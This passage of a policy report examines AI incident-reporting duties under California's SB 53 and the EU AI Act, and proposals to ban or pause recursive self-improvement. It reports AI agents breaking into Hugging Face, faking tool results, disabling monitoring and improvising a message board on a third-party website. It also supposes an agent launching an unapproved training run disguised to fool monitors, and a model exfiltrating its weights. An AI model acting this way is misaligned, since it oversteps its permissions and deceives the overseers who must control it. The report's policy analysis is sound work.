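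India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued a more practical warning about attacks by AI agents on 15 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) explains that some of the agents had strayed from AI companies' safety tests, while criminals ran others. Both kinds exploited old, well-known security gaps, so some of the best defences may be ordinary ones. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the targeted companies did not know their networks had been breached. Companies cannot report breaches they have not noticed, so an official warning level could stay low while incidents accumulated.

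## Reporting duties in California and the European Union

California and the European Union now require companies to disclose some of the information that a public warning system needs and that companies might otherwise withhold. Both sets of rules explicitly cover loss of control. However, the duty to report an incident usually begins only after people have been harmed or security has failed.

### What California requires

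Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first such law in the United States. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

The law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

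SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Evading control therefore counts only if it creates a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale.

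The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception do not count.

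Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* explains that developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. Under the statute, developers must send the 24-hour warning to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police. An ordinary report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

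A separate duty also covers internal use, and it is probably the most relevant one to automated AI research. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Their published safety frameworks must also explain how they manage this risk, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

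Officials could learn of a danger from these summaries before it causes an incident, but the public will not see them, because the law exempts them from public-records requests. Their contents also depend on what the company decided to assess. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a law that requires companies to report assessments but sets no minimum standard for them rewards companies for assessing less.

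Employee reports might fill some of the gaps. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their employer is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer who notices a strange training run may not have this protection if the job doesn't include assessing or managing such risks, although California's general whistleblower laws may still help.

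### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models as possible sources of systemic risk.

The details are in a Code of Practice, which is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The Code names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The possible causes it lists for loss of control include deception, self-replication, self-improvement, and a model's ability to create or improve other AI models autonomously.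 This describes uncontrolled AI development much more closely than California's definition does, and it does not require any deaths.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a signatory identifies and analyses each systemic risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. The signatory must complete this process at least before placing a model on the market. It must also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, including during development, at points it has set in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or the model becomes available to a new group of users.

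A company that divides a risk into tiers must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached, which serves as a kind of early warning. The company must justify its estimate, which may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Anthropic's warning threshold could help with this, since a company whose progress has doubled should presumably move its dates earlier.

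The Act itself requires providers to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines, which run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
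| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If the incident continues, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for companies not to report.

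The Code clearly covers self-exfiltration, but the Act's definition of a serious incident mentions only death and harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment. A company that had not signed the Code could therefore argue that it did not have to report a model that copied itself elsewhere but did no damage. Even for signatories, the Code leaves the criteria for serious incidents somewhat open, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out.

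The Code also includes measures to prevent such an escape. According to ASIS International, companies must sandbox models to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, check training data for tampering, and run background checks on people who could access unreleased weights.

### What the authorities can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models to evaluate them, and impose fines. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that it can also restrict a model's availability in the EU in extreme cases (Agence Europe, *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). The largest fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*), so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be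 fined up to €600 million.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. That is a small sum for such a company, though a public lawsuit might do more damage than the penalty. The Office of Emergency Services can review reports and pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but the law gives it no power to test a model or order a company to stop training one.

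### An unauthorised training run under both regimes

Suppose a research agent at a large developer uses valid credentials to start a training run that nobody has approved. An engineer finds the run nine days later. The resulting model has stayed on the company's computers and harmed nobody.

In California, the company would probably not have to report this. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires deception, but the agent did not deceive anyone. The event might appear in the next summary of risks from internal use. If the engineer found the run on 2 January and the next summary was due on 31 March, the state might not learn of it for 88 days, and might then receive only a sentence or two.

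The answer could change if the agent had labelled the run as an approved job to get past the company's monitors. That would look like deception outside a test, but the company would still have to decide whether it showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. A run that trained a powerful model to evade monitoring might well show such a risk, while a small run that tuned a coding assistant probably would not. If the incident qualified, the company would have 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services.

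The attorney general might have an easier case based on the company's published framework, because SB 53 penalises large developers that break theirs. If the framework required human approval for every training run, the company might have broken it even if the incident was not reportable.

Under the EU Code, the company would have to ask whether the run was a serious cybersecurity breach. An agent exceeding its permissions inside the company's own network may not count as one, particularly if it used credentials the company had given it. If the company thought the run was a serious breach, it would have to send the AI Office a first report within five days. The Office could then ask for logs, evaluate the company's models and require better safeguards. Its legal authority would be clearer for models the company already sold in Europe than for the new, unreleased one.

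Small changes to the facts produce quite different duties:

| What the engineer finds | California | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| An unapproved run, openly labelled | Probably no incident report | Probably no incident report |
| A run disguised to fool monitors | 15 days, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 5 days, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Weights copied to outside machines, with no injuries | As above: only deception could make it reportable | 5 days |
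| A death caused by the new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are still in imminent danger | 10 days |

The third row shows the largest gap. A model moving its own weights out of the company would be one of the clearest signs of lost control, yet California might not require a report until someone had been killed or injured. In both places, the company first judges whether an incident must be reported, and the reporting period never starts if nobody discovers the run.

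### The incidents of 2026

The July break-in by OpenAI's agents was an early case for both regimes. Arnold and Llerena concluded that SB 53 arguably did not require OpenAI to report it. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception category could apply. The break-in happened during a test that was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. But it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and harder still to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

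They were writing within days of the disclosure. METR later found faked tool results, which make it easier to argue that deception occurred. The incidents OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents disabled monitoring, fit the category even better. For both, the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk would still be an obstacle. California has other ways to act, since its lawsuit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance law.

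OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, but according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company filed no formal report on a May incident involving RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers revealed that incident in September and alleged that OpenAI's agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI described the agents' tasks as harmless and could not confirm the allegation. It also did not report a case in which agents had used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report serious incidents rather narrowly.

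That reading could be right, because the two events may not have caused serious harm. But officials looking for a pattern would want to know about agents improvising a message board on someone else's website, because OpenAI's agents did something very similar before they attacked Hugging Face.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily,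 but that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not found that either company broke the law.

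### Whether the research exemption applies

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a strong defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The agents in both cases were undergoing tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an escaped agent into service. He also thinks the law's drafters never imagined this problem.

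An unnamed Commission official replied that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing, but could if a model escaped and affected the European market. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why regulators would want the power, but it does not show that the Act gives it to them. The Commission has at least two better arguments. First, under the Act, providers of models with systemic risk must assess dangers that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Second, some of the agents in the attack ran a model that was already public, so the exemption for unreleased models may not cover them. Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act covers some models that their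 developers never release.

Even if the Commission wins, that might not help much with the unauthorised training run. Under the official's test, the Act becomes enforceable when a model escapes and affects the market, and the run involved neither. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

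### Does disclosure come soon enough?

One argument for disclosure is that companies know much more about their models than governments do. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, an expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, and SB 53 is meant to put those recommendations into law. Reports of real incidents can also settle arguments that laboratory tests cannot. After OpenAI described the July attack, outside researchers and employees of rival companies quickly raised questions about the sandbox, the agents' instructions and the delay before anyone noticed.

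Critics reply that most of the required reports arrive after the harm they might have helped prevent. Even without a report, a government would almost certainly learn that an AI system had killed 50 people. Arnold and Llerena support mandatory reporting but object that developers must establish deception or increased risk before they have to report anything, since reports are meant to help officials investigate those questions. They would extend the duty to unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, and security failures, even when nobody has been harmed.

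The proposal would produce many more reports, so it includes ways to limit the burden. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, combine and anonymise some reports, and send only a brief notice while they are still containing an incident. Officials would get powers to investigate and to adjust the rules as they learned which events mattered. This seems a better balance than the present law, although somebody would have to read the additional reports.

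The AI Office may already be short of such people. When independent experts finished drafting the Code's safety chapter in 2025, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers took effect. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the signatories also complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

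Incidents involving many agents pose another difficulty. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticised draft EU guidance on serious incidents for assuming that each incident is a single failure of one system. The guidance concerned a different part of the Act, but the objection also applies here. In the July attack, many of the agents' individual actions would have looked too minor to report.

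Neither regime treats faster development as an incident. If a company's agents tripled the pace of its research without breaking any rules, the company would not have to file the incident reports due within 15 days in California or five in the EU. Officials might learn of the change from California's confidential summaries or from a revised estimate under the EU Code. These summaries and estimates are the closest either regime comes to an early warning of recursive self-improvement, and both rely on the company's own assessment.

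### Federal bills that would replace state rules

California's duties may not last in their present form. Newsom justified the law partly by "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" in his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Some members of Congress want to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked states from enforcing most such laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That September, Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, which proposed another temporary block.

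Supporters of pre-emption argue that differing state rules are expensive to follow and that AI is a national matter. The first argument is fairly weak for incident reporting, because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. The second argument is stronger. Arnold and Llerena note that states often lack the expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security threats, and that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI.

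Federal agencies can investigate under older laws. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. But such a demand comes after officials have heard that something went wrong.

Under SB 53, California can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least equivalent. If a federal bill instead cancelled state laws without replacing them, American officials would lose the regular summaries of risk from internal use, and might have to ask the European AI Office for information about companies based in California. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries only after they have signed an agreement to protect it.

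## Proposals to ban or pause self-improving AI

Reporting rules let a company continue the research it reports on. Some politicians and campaigners want governments to stop part of that research, at least until someone can show that it is safe. The 2024 red line against AI systems that improve themselves without human approval was an early version. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. They had not done so by early December, but that summer's incidents had led to several more concrete proposals.

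### From limits on self-improvement to a global halt

The narrowest proposal came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. In his statement of 28 September 2026, Brakel asked countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement until researchers knew how to make it safe. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, had already urged much the same. Brakel did not define the limit or say who would enforce it, so his proposal depends on governments being willing to apply pressure. Four days earlier, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, had asked for a complete halt to developing recursive self-improvement. He also wanted licences for AI systems, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and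 the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants a US law banning self-improving AI. On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that he later described a "skinny bill" for such a ban as a priority for the new Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to a much broader bill he had already introduced with Senator Bernie Sanders. The skinny bill is therefore still mostly an intention, and its effect would depend on how he defines self-improvement.

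Representative Ro Khanna of California, another Democrat, has offered a more detailed proposal. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban models that recursively improve themselves. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards, logs or kill switches would face criminal penalties. Khanna shared only a summary of the bill when he announced it in late September.

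The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September, would forbid much more. It combines three measures:

- A permanent ban on superintelligence, which the bill defines as a system that beats people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- A ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence.
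- A temporary pause on developing advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations.

The bill lists six precursor traits. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), others include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify the system's own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, even if a company used it only internally.

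A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce these rules. Companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

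*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the pause would begin immediately and end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length is hard to predict, because a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who wanted it to end sooner could rush through weak rules.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on even modest AI rules. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Some employees of AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. British lawmakers also have a bill to ban superintelligent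 AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

The broadest proposal is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published in November 2025. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause would apply. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

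The coalition would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Without this rule, better algorithms would let a developer build a stronger model without exceeding the limit on training. But the rule would cover much ordinary computer science. The institute also concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

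### The call led by Finland and Norway

Governments outside the United States and China have mostly called for international control of AI without specifying a ban. In September 2026, during the opening of the UN General Assembly, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They declared that AI must remain under human control and called for governments to manage its risks internationally. Brakel said this was the first time heads of state had recognised that companies could not manage these risks alone. He also credited world leaders with calling for an international institution to govern AI.

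Neither the United States nor China joined. Since most frontier developers are in those two countries, the signatories cannot stop the training runs that concern them most. They do have some leverage. They could bar unsafe companies from their markets, as Aguirre proposes, or help pay for the technology that a later agreement would need.

President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI when he addressed the Assembly. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, according to Roll Call. But he also hosted Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington that week, and both Sanders and Khanna urged the two leaders to discuss limits. Sanders wanted them to ban superintelligence, while Khanna asked for basic inspections and safety standards, which would be easier to agree on and would give each side practice at checking on the other.

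### When Anthropic says it would stop

Some of the companies have also expressed conditional interest in slowing down. In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The company expected that it would slow or pause if systems existed to verify that others had stopped, and if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

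Anthropic's statement describes what it expects to do, which is weaker than a promise. Its condition depends on verification systems that nobody has built, so the position requires no sacrifice from the company for now. Anthropic has committed to researching such systems and helping to build them, and progress on that work would be better evidence of its intentions than the statement.

Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would achieve less than a wider pause. It could stop immediately, but another company would take the lead, and governments would be no closer to a joint decision. Anthropic thinks a wider pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would need to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

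Agreeing on the conditions for ending a pause may be especially hard. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The group met in October 2026 at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. Its members filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing security holes in computer systems to understanding how to align much more advanced AI. One condition, which Conitzer doubts was a joke, was that the AI must not launch probes to colonise most of the universe.

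He thinks the members disagreed because they had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, which would mostly act through computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow, or AI that understands the world in ways people can't follow at all. Better cybersecurity would be a sensible precaution against the first kind but of little use against the last. Two governments could agree to pause "until it is safe" and later discover that they had meant very different things.

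### How one country could check on another

Checking compliance with a ban or pause begins with tracking AI chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so sales records can show roughly who owns large numbers of them. The records become less reliable when buyers resell chips or smuggle them across borders, and they do not show what the chips are used for.

How many chips a developer needs depends on the size of the forbidden run. Suppose that one chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for an H100. A run of 10²⁵ operations would then take

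10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

With 10,000 chips, the developer would finish in about 29 days. With only 16 chips, even the 10²⁴ operations the draft treaty allows would take almost five years, which is why the treaty can leave such small groups of chips alone. Newer chips are faster, and better algorithms need fewer operations, so the limits would have to fall over time.

Ten thousand such chips would draw perhaps 14 megawatts with their cooling, about as much as 10,000 American homes. An unexplained building with that demand would be fairly easy to find from electricity records, satellite pictures or the heat it gives off. But a run on the same chips would use less than 5% of the power in a declared 300-megawatt data centre. A secret data centre is therefore probably easier to find than a secret run in a known one.

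Power use also reveals little about the purpose of the work. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers, which looks much like serving customers. To distinguish the two, inspectors would need access to the machines or to trustworthy records from them. They might choose a few saved points in a declared training run, repeat the computation between them and check that the results match. This could catch a company that had misdescribed a run, but it would not detect a run on undeclared machines. Devices that record a chip's work in a form its owner cannot alter would help, and Brakel wants governments to invest in such hardware verification now. He also reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed on-site inspectors to test the safety of their systems.

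Interviews with staff can reveal things that machines do not record, such as why the company started a run and whether anyone tried to disguise it. A secret is harder to keep when hundreds of engineers know about it, especially if the law protects whistleblowers. But this check weakens as AI agents take over the work, because a company whose agents design and launch most experiments might need only a few people to know about a forbidden one.

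Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Satellites can photograph a silo, which is large, fixed and built for one purpose, whereas a training run uses general-purpose chips that can do permitted work the next day. The reward for cheating is also unusually large, because whoever continues while others pause may gain the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify each other's promises, but adds that such arrangements took decades to build and that there will not be that much time with AI. It considers even detecting a violation much harder for AI than for other technologies, and treats verifying that everyone has stopped as a higher standard than detection.

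Inspectors who looked only for large training runs would also miss self-improvement like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which did not change the model's weights. A treaty against self-improvement would need to cover agents' code and memory as well, which fit on an ordinary laptop. A limit on very large training runs therefore seems much easier to verify than a complete ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

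### Conitzer's game between two rivals

People often describe the race to self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Some participants at the October event disputed this description. Conitzer tested it with a simple game in which two players, such as companies or countries, each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement or hold back.

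A player that starts gains a benefit of 1. Each start also causes expected damage r to both players. If the damage adds up, one player's results are as follows:

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player starts** | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| **Player holds back** | −r | 0 |

The rival faces the same choice, so the table applies to both players. In either column, starting is better than holding back by 1 − r, so a player does better by starting whenever r is below 1, whatever it expects its rival to do. But starting together is better for both players than holding back together only if 1 − 2r is positive, meaning r is below one half.

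To see how beliefs about safety enter, suppose that a failure would cost each player three times the benefit of starting. A player that puts the chance of failure at one in four then has r = 3 × ¼ = 0.75. The other two rows below use chances of one in twelve and one in two, which give the other values of r that Conitzer works through:

| Believed chance of failure | r | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
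|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

In the first row, both players start and are glad they did. The second row is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both start and end up worse off than if neither had, so an enforceable agreement would help them both. In the third row, starting harms the player that does it, so a player that believed these numbers would hold back without a treaty, even if its rival went ahead.

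The third result depends on the assumption that a second start adds to the damage. It might not. If recursive self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does, one attempt is as dangerous as two. With r at 1.5, the results become:

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player starts** | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Player holds back** | −1.5 | 0 |

The best choice now depends on the rival. The player should hold back if the rival does, but if the rival starts, the player already bears the full risk and may as well collect the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer thinks this game is closer to an argument people sometimes make for going ahead, that somebody else will do it anyway.

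Conitzer compares the situation to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each likes candles, but one candle could burn down the building. If one neighbour is going to light candles regardless, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. But it would be absurd for both to light them when they could agree not to. Conitzer suggests that people might reach this position through habit, because they used to light small, harmless candles and kept expecting each other to light candles after only large ones were available. AI developers may likewise expect one another to keep going because they always have.

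The Stag Hunt also suggests how reliable verification has to be. If q is the chance that the rival secretly starts, holding back loses the player 1.5q on average, while starting loses 0.5 in every case. Holding back is therefore better as long as q is below one third. If the player thought the danger much greater, with r at 10, it should hold back unless it was more than 90% sure that its rival would cheat. Inspections can therefore be imperfect, as long as they make cheating unlikely enough given the players' own estimates of the danger. Players that are more afraid can accept more doubt.

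The same table shows how one confident player can undo a pause. Suppose the confident player believes r is 0.25 and the worried player believes it is 1.5. The confident player starts whatever the other does. The worried player expects this and starts too, preferring a loss of 0.5 to a loss of 1.5. In this case, evidence that changed the confident player's mind might do more good than a promise from the worried player.

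Conitzer thinks the damage probably adds up partially, rather than fully or not at all. Suppose a second start adds half as much damage as the first. By the same comparisons, the game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between two thirds and 1, and a Stag Hunt when r is between 1 and 2. When r is above 2, each player should hold back regardless of what the other does.

Conitzer's game simplifies the real situation by assuming that a player neither gains nor loses from its rival's benefits. If each player instead lost as much as its rival gained, as Trump's remark about winning implies, then at any positive level of risk both would do worse by starting together than by holding back together, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever r was below 1. Real developers also automate their research gradually and may never face a clear moment of choice, though Conitzer notes that people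 could create one by defining a red line. He doesn't estimate r, and argues that nobody can call recursive self-improvement safe while its risks are so poorly understood.

### Definitions that could outlaw ordinary work

Reason argues that the red line in the Sanders–Casar bill does a poor job of separating dangerous work from useful work. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. Its first precursor trait covers any system that can automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. It is debatable whether doubling the pace of progress counts as "greatly", but agents already automate some research, and the bill's sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the leading companies would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional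 ones.

A ban on systems that can modify their own functions could apply even more widely. For example, it could forbid a university laboratory from repeating the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment.

Casar has replied that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he is excited about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. This answers the fear of a total ban, but it does not specify what the bill would cover. A better reply may be that the sponsors meant to cover some current systems because they consider them dangerous. That position is coherent but radical, and supporters of a narrow ban might not realise they were endorsing it.

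The bill's definition of superintelligence has also changed. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, along with any that someone could easily modify to do so. Later accounts of the bill describe a system that surpasses people in most domains or tasks. A model could match people at many tasks well before it surpassed them at most, so the earlier definition could apply sooner. Under either definition, someone would have to choose the tasks and decide which people to compare the system with.

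The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, opposed the version of the bill announced on 3 September. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a new agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But he considers a permanent ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and the bill naive about how hard such abilities are to measure. He prefers language from Aguirre that would let developers build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after demonstrating "with high assurance" to a capable independent authority that they had sufficient control. Under it, work on narrower tools and on systems well below the frontier could continue.

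Unlike a permanent ban, this conditional approach gives companies a reason to invest in safety research. It also moves much of the difficulty from the legislature to the authority, which would have to decide what counts as high assurance. Khanna's planned bill takes a similar approach to self-improvement. It mentions models that change their own shutdown controls, which is a more specific thing for inspectors to look for than a general capacity to accelerate research.

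### Who gains from a partial pause

A ban that only some developers obey could help the others. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. Marcus says the proposed ban would guarantee that the United States falls behind, and some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

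Casar's answer, according to Roll Call, is that no other industry makes its own voluntary commitments based on how much risk it is willing to accept. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would stop or pause if their systems outran their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to honour this commitment. That is a little too harsh on OpenAI, which paused training of its Astra model for two weeks in the summer of 2026. But in February Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back inadequately protected models, so there is good reason not to rely on the companies' policies alone.

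A national law would remove the pressure that American companies put on one another, which could matter a great deal because several of the leading developers are American. It would not directly restrain foreign rivals, but the bill requires the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. If Trump is right that the United States leads China "by a lot", a short pause would do less harm than he implies. Under a permanent ban, though, any lead would eventually run out.

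Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on which of Conitzer's games applies. If a second project adds a lot of danger, an American pause reduces the total risk even if a rival continues. If one project is as dangerous as two, the pause protects nobody unless the rival joins, and the United States gives up the benefits of its own project. Supporters of a unilateral pause can argue that it might persuade others to join, but they have little direct evidence for this.

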